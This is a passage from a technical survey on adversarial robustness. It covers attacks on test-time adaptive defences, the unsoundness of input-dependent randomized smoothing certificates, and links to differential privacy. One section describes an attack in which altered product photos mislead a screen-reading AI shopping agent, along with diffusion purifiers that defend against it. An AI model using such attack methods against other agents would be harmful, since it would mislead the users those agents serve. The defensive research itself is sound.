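When the purifier's exact gradient is unavailable or takes too much compute, some attackers run the purifier normally but replace it with a simpler function, often the identity, when they compute gradients. This technique, called BPDA, works well against some purifiers and badly against others, so a failed BPDA attack is weak evidence of robustness.

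A purifier that adds random noise causes a different problem for the attacker, because a gradient from one run may be of little use in the next. The attacker can solve this by averaging the gradients of many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. But averaging multiplies the computation needed to attack systems that are already slow. An attack with 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step has to run the purifier 2,000 times for each image.

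To avoid these difficulties, several inventors of adaptive defences computed perturbations on the underlying static model and tested them on the full system. This test can mislead when the static model is already robust. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if its attack fails, so most of the "perturbed" images are unaltered. For example, SODEF, a defence that replaces part of the network with a differential equation, seemed to raise the static model's robust accuracy from 53.9% to 60.9%. When Croce's group instead transferred the most damaging perturbations they had found, including those that had not fooled the static model, robust accuracy was 52.2%.

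### Nine defences retested in 2022

Croce's group designed a separate attack for each of nine published defences. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10, usually on 1,000 images, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 in all but one case. The table gives the robust accuracy reported in the original papers, the accuracy under the new attacks, and the accuracy of the static model without the defence.

| Defence | Reported | Measured | Static model |
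|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the provisional label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Hedge defence: moves the image to raise the total loss over all classes | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Contrastive purifier: restores structure typical of natural images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SODEF: passes features through a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-purifier: makes the image look unperturbed to a detector network | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
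| Score-based purifier: adds noise and removes it with a trained network | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD: takes one step towards images that a detector considers clean | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's activations (limit 2/255) | 34.5% (reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Self-supervised purifier: makes two altered views of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The attack on the anti-adversary defence used only the predicted labels. It reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence, as expected, because the defence leaves those labels unchanged. Perturbations computed directly on the static model reduced accuracy further, to 63.7% in both cases.

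The score-based purifier adds noise to ten copies of the image, denoises each with a trained network and averages the classifier's outputs. Its gradients can be computed directly, but the original evaluation used BPDA, which only approximates them. Croce's group computed the actual gradients, averaged them over 200 noise draws and found that robust accuracy was less than half the reported figure.

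"Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control" reported 50% accuracy under attack and described a defence-aware attack as infeasible, because the attacker would have to force all the corrections to zero. But the system can still fail with non-zero corrections. "Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses" first reproduced the original attack, which left 34.5% accuracy. Its next attack let the defence choose its corrections, held them fixed and took the gradient of the final classification. This approximation ignores how the corrections respond to the input, yet it lowered the accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger attack with the same gradient lowered it to 5.6%.

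None of the five defences built on a robust static model improved on it, and four scored lower. Three of those four losses were two percentage points or less, so the study is better evidence that the defences did not help than that they did harm. The other four defences improved on their static models, but those models had almost no robustness. The score-based purifier gained the most, 33.7 points, but was still well below the adversarially trained models in the same table.

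Results varied more on other data. On photographs of house numbers, AID-purifier raised the robust accuracy of a weak static model from 10.5% to 25.0% under the strongest attack Croce's group tried. The group wrote that its results "do not challenge the whole idea" of adaptive defences and expected that future ones could still bring large gains.

### Newer purifiers and stronger attacks

Many newer purifiers use diffusion models, which are networks trained to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. DiffPure, a well-known example, adds noise to the received image and then denoises it, which should remove the perturbation along with the noise. An attack that uses exact gradients has to calculate them through all the denoising steps, and storing the intermediate results can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

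*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) removed this obstacle with a method called gradient checkpointing. The program saves the image and the noise at each step, then recalculates the rest one step at a time while working backwards through the purifier. This doubles the running time, but the graphics card needs no more memory for 1,500 steps than for a few. In the paper's test, the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps.

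They attacked purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with the usual L∞ limit of 8/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 70.6% in its original paper. A purifier that uses another type of diffusion model reached 35.3%. A third purifier, which takes 1,500 small random steps towards images to which an energy-based model assigns high likelihood, reached 49.8% under a BPDA attack but only 6.1% under an attack that used exact gradients. On 100 ImageNet images with a limit of 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with 40.9% and 44.4% in the original paper.

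Du and colleagues also found that randomness can make a defence look weaker than it is. A test that counts an attack as successful after a single wrong answer includes answers that were wrong by chance. They tested DiffPure on perturbations from an earlier attack, DiffAttack. The reported accuracy was 46.9%, but they measured 61.6% when they based each classification on 50 purified copies. They therefore also used 50 copies to check their own attacks.

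TARO, the purifier from Wesego and Rooshenas, optimizes the image instead of running the denoising process once. At each step it adds different amounts of noise to the current image and denoises each copy. The copy with more noise, u_c, loses more of the perturbation but also more detail. The copy with less noise, u_f, keeps more of both. TARO then moves the image towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much detail it restores. A value of 1.5 gave the best L∞ robustness in their basic tests.

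TARO reached a robust accuracy of 88.3% on CIFAR-10 in the main test, well above the 65% to 66% that Wesego and Rooshenas list for adversarially trained models with a similar network. But the attack in that test approximated the gradient through the purifier with a single step. When they ran AutoAttack through the entire optimization, accuracy fell to 71.1%. A version of TARO that also uses a network trained on examples of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5%.

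These are the strongest recent results for test-time adaptation on CIFAR-10 in this group of studies, but the full attack covered only 128 images, so the 87.5% has a margin of error of about six points. The basic version's score also depended heavily on the attack, falling from 88.3% to 71.1%. Part of TARO's update blocks gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas found that removing this block made little difference, but they used the weaker, approximate attack for that test.

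Purifiers can also protect AI agents that act on what they see on a screen. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to choose one of five products on a shopping page. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product, with an L∞ limit of 64/255. Changes of that size are visible, but people could still recognise the products.

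The defence was tested first against attacks designed without knowledge of it, then against attacks optimized through it on the same 60 pages. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly.

| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise without denoising | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
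| Divide-and-Conquer diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The last purifier kept most of its robustness but lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 percentage points. With 60 pages, the 95% interval for its 80.8% is 70.8% to 90.0%. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' scores against informed attackers as upper bounds, because gradients through the denoiser and fresh noise are hard to estimate.

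Tests of two purifiers that adjust the noise to the input found no clear benefit from doing so. Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to regions that receive more of the agent model's attention, and removing this feature made no statistically clear difference. SSNI, which estimates a noise level for each input, kept 56.7% against attackers who did not know the defence, while a fixed noise level with the same accuracy on clean pages kept 75.0%. SSNI's estimate hardly changed when the attacker altered a photograph, so it applied too little noise.

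The largest gains that have survived these stronger attacks come from purifiers that add random noise, and on shopping pages much of the benefit came from a noise level that did not depend on the input. Adding noise does not give these purifiers a certificate, because the smoothing proof requires the denoiser to receive only the noisy copy. TARO, for example, uses the input image without added noise again at every step.

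### What a missing proof leaves open

A successful attack shows only that one system fails on one image. The failures of 2022 and 2026 are a reason to distrust high scores from weak tests, but they do not show that every deterministic adaptation rule is unsafe.

Some such rules are harmless. The anti-adversary defence never changes the predicted label in exact arithmetic, so any certificate for the static classifier also holds for the adaptive one. Adaptation can also increase the true radius. If the rule in the example with one number is instead θ(x) = (x − 1)/2, the threshold for the input 1 is still 0, so a calculation with a frozen threshold still gives a radius of 1. But the complete system returns label 1 whenever x > −1, so its true radius is 2.

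The calculation that holds the threshold fixed is wrong in both versions because the threshold changes with the perturbation. A proof about one component also does not establish that the whole network is robust. SODEF relies on the stability of its differential equation, but that stability does not guarantee the label the network returns. When measured, SODEF did slightly worse than its static model.

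### A guarantee for learners that see the test inputs

The best theoretical case for adaptation comes from transductive learning, in which a learner receives the unlabelled test inputs together with its training data. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for such a learner against an attacker who can replace test inputs with anything. Their learner may abstain on inputs that look unreliable.

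The learner first trains a binary classifier h on n labelled examples. Next, n test inputs are drawn from the same distribution. The attacker knows the training data, the correct labelling rule, h and the learning algorithm, and may alter any number of the test inputs in any way. The learner then examines the resulting inputs without their labels and decides on which ones to trust h.

Rejectron looks for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Which of the two is right cannot be determined from the training data, so Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a small fraction ε of the test set.

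The proof relies on the correct labelling rule being one of the possible rivals. That rule agrees with h on the training data, because h makes no training errors. If h still made mistakes on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the correct rule would disagree with it on exactly those inputs, and the search would not have stopped. This holds for any test set, including one designed by an attacker who knows the full algorithm. The learner also rejects few genuine inputs, because it never rejects a training example and genuine test inputs come from the same distribution.

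With probability at least 1 − δ over the training examples and the original test inputs, both the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong and the share of original inputs that it would reject are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

In this formula, δ is a failure probability, not a perturbation, and d is the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million.

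Rejectron is deterministic, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that the attacker can work out in advance which inputs it will reject. The theorem still holds, so a deterministic system that adapts to its inputs can have a guarantee. The proof works because it covers the learner's response to every possible test set.

Seeing the test inputs also gives the learner information that a fixed classifier lacks. Suppose the correct rule assigns label 1 to an unknown interval on a line, but all the training examples have label 0. The interval could lie in any gap between them. An attacker who finds one point that a fixed classifier gets wrong can fill the test set with copies of it, the repeated exploitation that worried Goodfellow. A learner that sees the test set can notice that many inputs fall in one gap and abstain there. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021)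 credits Goldwasser's group with proving that unlabelled test inputs are necessary for such guarantees. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis, likewise argues that handling arbitrary test inputs requires both transductive learning and permission to abstain.

The assumptions are demanding, because the correct rule must belong to the class, stay the same at test time and fit the training data perfectly. If the best available classifier has an error rate of η, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. The learner also needs many test inputs at once. For a combined rate of ε, the numbers of training examples and test inputs it needs both grow in proportion to d/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the class. A large neural network can have a VC dimension far above its number of training images, in which case the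 bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

Unlike a certificate for a single image, the guarantee limits the number of errors in a batch but does not identify which inputs are safe. It also protects only unaltered inputs from rejection, so an attacker who changes every image may cause the learner to abstain on all of them.

Neural network defences have borrowed the idea of learning from test inputs without meeting the theorem's conditions. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* broke earlier versions of these defences. It also reports that repeating adversarial training at test time with fresh randomness significantly improved robustness against the attacks in that study, though this result does not guarantee robustness against other attacks.

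## When the noise level depends on the input

A defender can combine randomized smoothing with test-time adaptation by choosing the noise level σ separately for each input. The usual certificate can then be false, because a perturbation can change which σ the system chooses. This can happen even though the system still adds Gaussian noise, counts votes and draws new noise for every query, so randomness alone does not make a certificate sound.

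### Why one noise level does not suit every image

A fixed σ is a compromise between large certified radii and accuracy. At σ = 0.25, even an image that lies far from every other class gets a radius of at most 0.95 with 100,000 votes. More noise would raise this limit, but it would also make the base classifier mislabel images that lie close to another class.

Noise also harms some classes more than others, because it shrinks the small, enclosed regions that some classes occupy in the input space. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) cite measurements of this effect on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.12, accuracy was 67% for cats, the worst class, and 92% for the best class. With σ = 1, it fell to 22% for cats but was 68% for ships.

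A natural remedy is to use little noise on images near a boundary between classes and more on images far from one. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) search for the noise level that gives each image the largest certified radius:

σ(x) = the σ that maximizes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Raising σ increases the factor in front, but it usually also reduces class A's lead over the other classes. The best σ therefore differs from image to image.

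The search starts from a preset level σ₀. At each step, the program adds noise to the image, estimates pA and pB from the base classifier's output, and calculates how the radius would change with σ. It can do this because it writes the noise as σ times a standard Gaussian vector, so changing σ only rescales that vector. It then adjusts σ slightly to increase the radius. Most experiments used one noise vector per step and between 100 and 900 steps. After the last step, the program certifies the image in the usual way at the final σ.

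On CIFAR-10, the reported share of images with a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5 rose from 40.1% to 47.8% without retraining, and to 50.4% when training also used a separate σ for each image. On ImageNet, the share rose from 49.0% to 53.6% without retraining, and to 58.4% with a separate σ for each image in training. The search increased certification time from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 110 to 136 seconds per ImageNet image.

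The search chooses σ without the correct label, so it may raise σ until a wrong class wins. When it started from σ₀ = 0.12, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.2% after 100 steps to 68.3% after 900. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the radius often has no maximum. If one class occupies everything outside a bounded region, the radius keeps growing with σ, and the search stops only because it runs out of steps.

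### A certificate for the wrong classifier

Write G(x; σ) for the label that the smoothed classifier returns for the input x at noise level σ. For every δ within the radius, the theorem of Cohen's group proves that

G(x + δ; σ(x)) = G(x; σ(x))

This statement keeps the noise at the level chosen for the original input x. But the deployed system chooses its noise level from x + δ, so a sound certificate has to establish that

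G(x + δ; σ(x + δ)) = G(x; σ(x))

The theorem says nothing about this equation unless σ(x + δ) equals σ(x).

A one-dimensional example shows that the difference matters. The base classifier returns B for inputs between −1 and 1, and A for all others. The adaptation rule picks whichever of σ = 0.25 and σ = 2 gives the larger radius. The table shows the calculation for two inputs.

| Input | σ | Probability of A | Label | Radius | Chosen? |
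|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 65.5% | A | 0.10 | no |
| 1.1 | 2 | 66.7% | A | 0.86 | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3% | B | 0.70 | yes |
| 0.3 | 2 | 62.1% | A | 0.62 | no |

At input 1.1, the system sets σ to 2, returns A and certifies a radius of 0.86. An attacker who lowers the input by 0.8, to 0.3, stays inside that radius. But at 0.3 the system sets σ to 0.25 and returns B, so the certificate is false.

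Every radius in the table is correct for a classifier that always uses the σ in its row. With σ fixed at 2, the smoothed classifier returns A for every input. With σ fixed at 0.25, the label changes at 1, which is exactly 0.10 from 1.1 and 0.70 from 0.3. The false certificate arises only because the system switches between the two classifiers.

The deployed predictor returns B between about −0.37 and 0.37, and A elsewhere. Its true radius is therefore 0.73 at 1.1 but only 0.07 at 0.3, about a tenth of the claimed 0.70.

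Requiring the final label to match the label at σ₀, in order to prevent the switch, doesn't repair the certificate. The objective in Alfarra et al. includes this requirement, although their published algorithm recomputes the leading label at every step. If σ₀ is 0.25 in the example, the system returns the labels of the classifier with σ = 0.25, which change at 1. At the input 1.1, it would still choose σ = 2 and claim a radius of 0.86, but the true radius would be 0.10.

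Súkeník and colleagues give a similar counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and 0 outside it. For an input 50 units from the origin, the search keeps raising σ, and with enough steps the claimed radius exceeds 50, so the certified region includes the origin. But a search that starts at the origin with σ₀ = 0.25 lowers the noise, and the system returns 1 instead of 0.

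The first version of the method by Alfarra's group used the ordinary certificate directly. The group later acknowledged that this is unsound and added a memory of earlier answers, discussed below.

### The worst case for two noise levels

A proof that covers the choice of σ has to compare two clouds of noisy inputs with different widths. Let σ₀ now be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson argument still works, but the worst region for the defender has a different shape. It again depends on the ratio of the two densities at each point z, whose logarithm is

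‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²) + constant

If the two noise levels are equal, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and the boundary of the worst region is flat, as before. If they differ, these terms remain and the boundary is a sphere.

Súkeník and colleagues work out both cases. When the perturbed input gets less noise than the original, the worst base classifier returns the wrong label B inside a ball, because the narrower cloud is more concentrated there. When the perturbed input gets more noise, it returns B everywhere outside a ball. The non-central chi-squared distribution gives the share of a Gaussian cloud that falls inside a ball. This share has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it.

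The earlier example has this shape, since the interval from −1 to 1 is a one-dimensional ball. When the input is 0.3, the interval contains 99.7% of the narrow cloud but only 38% of the wide one. The two noise levels therefore give different labels for the same unperturbed input.

This effect grows with the number of pixel values, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. With σ = 0.5, the L2 length of the noise is almost always close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. With σ = 0.475, only 5% lower, it is usually close to 26.3. Suppose a base classifier returns A whenever a noisy copy lies more than 27 units from x, and B whenever it lies closer. At x, it would return A for about 98% of noisy copies when σ = 0.5 and B for about 98% when σ = 0.475.

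For an image with d values, the analysis gives a limit on how far the noise level may fall. If s = σ₁²/σ₀² is below 1, and

ln s + 1 − s < (2/d) ln(1 − pA)

then no proof based only on pA and the two noise levels can certify x + δ, however small δ is. For large images, the greatest reduction in σ that this allows is roughly √(−ln(1 − pA)/d), as a fraction of σ₀. The table gives the lowest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the limit permits. MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits, and the ImageNet figures assume 256 by 256 pixels.

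| pA | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999 and σ = 0.5, the certified radius would be about 1.5 if the noise level were the same for every input. To certify even a radius of 1 with adaptive noise, the defender must at least ensure that no input within that distance gets a σ below 0.476. For an image of ImageNet's size, the limit rises to 0.497. The actual requirement is stricter, because the table covers only the difference in width, and the perturbation also moves the centre of the noise distribution.

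Súkeník and colleagues argue that the relative difference in σ between two typical images must shrink in proportion to 1/√d, even though images with more pixels tend to lie farther apart. The extra distance gives a slowly changing σ more room to vary, but distances to the boundary between classes grow as well. A useful certificate therefore needs a larger radius and hence more noise, which means σ must change even more slowly.

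For a given σ₀ and pA, the proof gives adaptive noise at best the same radius as fixed noise at level σ₀. Any benefit has to come from choosing a better σ₀ for the image.

These limits don't prove that trained networks are vulnerable. Both counterexamples use artificial classifiers, and a real network is unlikely to label photographs by the length of the noise. Súkeník's group consider it very unlikely that the search by Alfarra's group keeps σ within 4% throughout a certified region, since its result depends on the starting level, the number of steps and random draws. That is a good reason to reject the certificates, but it doesn't show how many CIFAR-10 images have an adversarial example inside the claimed radius.

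A defender can avoid the limits by proving an additional property of the system, for instance that every input in the certified region gets the same σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the ordinary radius then remains valid within that region.

### Noise that changes slowly

Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid scheme, which limits how quickly σ may change. For a small constant r, it requires that any two inputs x and x′ satisfy

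|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖₂

At distance a from x, the noise level must then lie between σ(x)e^(−ra) and σ(x)e^(ra). The attacker can influence σ, but the proof covers the worst case within these bounds.

Checking every σ in this range would be impractical, but the group proved that checking the two extremes is enough. If the wrong label's probability stays below one half at both extremes for a given distance, it also stays below one half for every σ in between. The program tries a series of distances and certifies up to the point where one of the extremes fails.

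The scheme still needs a rule that obeys the limit. Súkeník's group used the distance from the input to its nearest training images:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp(r(D(x) − m))

D(x) is the average distance to the 20 nearest training images, m is a constant that centres the values, and σ_b is a base noise level. Moving the input by a distance a changes its distance to any training image by at most a, so D(x) changes by at most a. The limit therefore holds by construction. The idea is that isolated images tend to lie far from class boundaries and can take more noise.

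The permitted variation is small. For a CIFAR-10 image with pA = 0.999, certifying a radius of 1 requires r below about 0.048, and the experiments used 0.01 and 0.02. With r = 0.01, an image whose nearest neighbours are five units farther away gets only about 5% more noise.

The benefits were correspondingly modest. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the scheme certified more images than fixed noise did at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the number of certified images fell to zero less abruptly at the largest certifiable radius. At 0.5 it generally did worse, because larger noise levels allow larger radii, and σ can change more over a longer distance, which worsens the worst case.

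Ordinary accuracy hardly changed: on CIFAR-10 with a base noise level of 0.12, it was 85.2% with adaptive noise and 85.1% with fixed noise. The differences between classes also stayed about the same, so the scheme did not fix the unfairness that partly motivated it. Certifying an image took 15 to 20 seconds instead of about 15. Numerical problems kept the group from using the method on ImageNet.

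They also tested the scheme on artificial data designed to suit their rule. Adaptive noise raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0% in two dimensions and from 83% to 85% in 60 dimensions, but gave no gain in 400 dimensions, where r had to be 0.005. They conclude that adaptive noise has "limited potential" to improve on fixed noise, though they hope that better rules for choosing σ will help. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, also reports no notable improvement in certified accuracy.

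### Remembering earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues took a different route to a valid certificate. Their revised system lets σ vary freely but stores every input it has answered, along with the label and the certified region. For each new input it computes a label and a region as before, and then compares them with the stored ones:

- If the new input lies inside a stored region with a different label, the system returns the stored label and shrinks the new region to fit inside the old one.
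- If the new input lies outside that region but the two regions overlap, the system keeps the new label and shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

Regions with different labels therefore never overlap. Once the system has certified an input, it returns the same label for every later input in that input's region.

The answers now depend on the order of the queries. Suppose the system in the one-number example receives 1.1 first. It returns A and reserves everything from 0.24 to 1.96 for that label. If 0.3 arrives next, it also gets A because it lies in the reserved region. If 0.3 arrives first, the system returns B and reserves everything from −0.40 to 1.00 for that label. The input 1.1 still gets A, but its radius shrinks from 0.86 to 0.10.

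An attacker who can submit inputs early can reserve a region for a wrong label before a legitimate user needs it. Súkeník and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test would report the result for the least favourable order of inputs. They also point out that the system must store every input it has answered, and that multiple devices would have to share one memory. Two phones with separate memories could give different labels inside the same certified region. Restarting a device has a similar effect because it erases its record of reserved regions.

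A more basic problem arises if the attack comes first. In a normal attack, the system receives the perturbed image and may never see the original. If the system's memory is empty, an attacker who replaces 1.1 with 0.3 gets the answer B, because the system has not yet reserved anything for A. Yet a test that submitted the clean input 1.1 would have recorded a correct label with a radius of 0.86.

Unlike with fixed noise, the system's certified accuracy is therefore not a lower bound on its accuracy under attack. The memory guarantees consistent answers within a session, but if the perturbed image arrives first, those answers may all be wrong.

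Alfarra's group acknowledge that their system depends on the order of its inputs. However, they found that regions with different labels never overlapped in their experiments, so the order made no difference to their results. They suggest this is because test images lie far apart compared with the certified radii, and because the trained classifier tends to give similar images the same label.

The distance between test images is weak evidence of security, since an attacker deliberately chooses perturbed images close to the originals. If the memory never changed an answer, the published radii come from the ordinary formula, which is not valid when σ varies.

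Súkeník and colleagues make the same point with a deliberately absurd system that uses very little noise and assigns a radius of 4 or 5 to every image in the CIFAR-10 test set. The 10,000 images are far enough apart that these regions would probably not overlap, so the memory would accept all of them. The system's reported results would then be better than those of every genuine method.

Alfarra et al. respond to this kind of objection by arguing that arbitrarily large regions would soon cause trouble, because later inputs would fall inside them and get wrong labels. That is true if the stream of inputs is long enough. But no such conflict occurred in their tests, so those tests could not have exposed the absurd system.

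### Computing the noise from the clean input

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) defend input-dependent noise without a memory or a limit on how fast it changes. Their method, UCAN, can give every pixel value its own noise level σᵢ and its own average offset μᵢ. For fixed values of these settings, the certificate is easy to derive. Dividing each pixel value by its σᵢ makes the noise equally strong in every direction, and the ordinary theorem then applies. If class A has probability at least pA and the other classes share the rest, the label stays the same whenever

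√((δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + …) < Φ⁻¹(pA)

This region is an ellipsoid, narrowest in the directions with the least noise. The offsets do not appear in the formula because they move both clouds by the same amount.

The noise settings can follow a fixed pattern, such as less noise in the middle of the image, or the defender can learn one set of values for a whole dataset. Either way, the settings are the same for every input, so the certificate is sound. The most powerful version of UCAN uses a small neural network, the generator, to compute σ and μ from each image. On CIFAR-10, this version reportedly certified 65% of test images at radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

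Hong and colleagues correctly describe a flaw in earlier adaptive methods, where the noise at x + δ may differ from the noise at x. They say UCAN avoids this flaw because its settings "depend solely on the clean input x" and stay the same for every perturbation of that input. Their proof then applies the ordinary theorem with the settings μ(x) and σ(x) held fixed.

The theorem is true, but it describes a separate classifier for each clean image. Write G(z; μ(x), σ(x)) for the label of an input z under the settings computed from x. The theorem proves that

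G(x + δ; μ(x), σ(x)) = G(x; μ(x), σ(x))

The system needs μ(x) and σ(x) to compute the left-hand side, but under attack it receives only x + δ. The paper's prediction algorithm passes its input image to the generator, so the deployed system computes μ(x + δ) and σ(x + δ) and returns the label G(x + δ; μ(x + δ), σ(x + δ)). The method by Alfarra's group has the same gap. In the one-number example, the radius of 0.86 at 1.1 is correct if σ is held at 2, but the deployed system still returns B when it receives 0.3.

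The certificate in randomized smoothing depends on the clean input x, because the probabilities at x determine the radius. Hong's group argue from this that randomized smoothing always depends on the clean input, but in ordinary smoothing the classifier itself does not depend on x. A radius computed in advance from a clean image therefore remains valid for a system that has never seen that image.

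UCAN's guarantee could apply if a trusted device computed the noise settings from the clean image and sent them over a channel the attacker could not alter. But the device could send the clean image or its label over the same channel, which would make the defence unnecessary.

The offsets show how little the theorem requires of the deployed system. A generator could use an ordinary, undefended classifier to choose a class for the image x, then set μ(x) = t − x, where t is a stock photograph of that class. The noisy copies would be centred on t instead of x, so the base classifier would recognise nearly all of them and the certified radius would be large. With the settings held fixed, a perturbed image x + δ would give copies centred on t + δ, and the label would stay the same, as the theorem guarantees.

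In deployment, an attacker only has to fool the undefended classifier. The generator then moves the image to a stock photograph of the wrong class, and the system returns that class with an equally large radius. The certified radii would be large on clean test images, but the system would be no more robust than the undefended classifier inside it.

Nothing suggests that Hong's group intended their generator to work like this. But they let each offset range from −1 to 1, which is enough to turn any image into any other on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. They also report that the trained generator produces large offsets to compensate for high noise levels. Part of the gain in their certified accuracy could therefore come from class information that the generator passes on through these offsets.

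The 65% figure is therefore not comparable with the certified accuracy of a classifier with fixed noise. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022), an earlier framework by members of the group, has an option that tunes the noise distribution for each test input to enlarge its radius. Results obtained with this option call for the same caution, because it is again unclear what noise the system would use if it received only the perturbed input.

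## What privacy analysis measures, and why it separates the two

A perturbation can change both the noisy copies of an image and any settings the system chooses based on that image. Differential privacy, a mathematical theory developed to protect personal records, measures both effects as leakage, which is how well someone who sees an intermediate result could tell the original image from a perturbed copy. Fixed Gaussian noise keeps leakage within a known limit, but a deterministic choice that differs between the two images always reveals which one was perturbed.

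### Nearby images as neighbouring databases

Removing names from a database does not reliably hide the people in it. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) recall in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that the *New York Times* identified people in search logs released by AOL, and that researchers did the same with Netflix data. Differential privacy instead sets a condition on the mechanism, the procedure that turns the data into a published result. Changing one person's record must hardly change the probability of any result. A hospital that publishes its patients' average cholesterol level can meet this condition by adding enough random noise to the average to hide any single patient's effect on it.

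Two databases are neighbours if they differ in one record. A mechanism M satisfies the standard definition if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + γ

The smaller β and γ are, the closer the two output distributions must be. Privacy researchers write ε and δ for these two numbers and call the property (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but δ already stands for the perturbation here.

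*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) applied this definition to a single image. Its method, PixelDP, treats the image as the database and the pixel values as the records. Two images are neighbours if they differ by a perturbation of at most a chosen size r, so the neighbours of an image x include every perturbed copy that the attacker may submit. The method does not address the privacy of the people whose data trained the network.

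Suppose that the mechanism adds noise to an image and returns the base classifier's label. At x, label A has probability pA and its strongest rival, B, has probability pB. The definition then limits both probabilities at any neighbour: A keeps at least (pA − γ)/e^β, and B gets at most e^β·pB + γ. A therefore stays ahead for every perturbation up to size r if

pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β)γ

PixelDP was the first certified defence to work with large ImageNet networks. Cohen's group later called the method "randomized smoothing" instead, because their tighter proof did not use differential privacy.

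### How much radius the first bound lost

To turn this condition into a radius, Lecuyer's group needed to know which values of β and γ a given amount of Gaussian noise achieves. They used a standard result, which holds for β up to 1:

σ = (r/β) · √(2 ln(1.25/γ))

Many pairs of β and γ satisfy this equation, and the defender can pick the pair that certifies the largest r. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the best pair gives a radius of about 0.195. The tight radius for the same classifier is 0.64, so the PixelDP radius is about 70% smaller.

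*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an intermediate step by Li and colleagues, who compared the two output distributions using Rényi divergence. Li and colleagues' bound gives about 0.52 in the example. All three certificates are true. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) calls the PixelDP bound "sound but slack".

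Much of the slack comes from the standard result about Gaussian noise. At the best pair in the example, β is 0.94 and the equation gives a γ of 0.069. An exact formula in the paper by Dong and colleagues gives 0.0016, about a fortieth as much. With exact values of γ, the PixelDP condition would certify about 0.52 as well.

The remaining loss arises because one pair of numbers only partly describes the difference between two distributions. A mechanism satisfies many such pairs, with γ shrinking as β grows. The best pair for bounding one label's probability may not be the best for another, so a tight certificate needs the full relationship between β and γ.

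### The trade-off function

In privacy analysis, an observer knows the clean image x and the perturbed image x + δ. The mechanism receives one of them, and the observer must use the output to decide which. The observer raises an alarm when the output seems to come from the perturbed image. The false-alarm rate α is the probability of an alarm when the mechanism received the clean image. The miss rate is the probability of no alarm when it received the perturbed one.

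A test that always raises the alarm never misses, but its false-alarm rate is 100%. The trade-off function T(α) is the lowest miss rate that any test can reach with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The higher T is, the less the output leaks.

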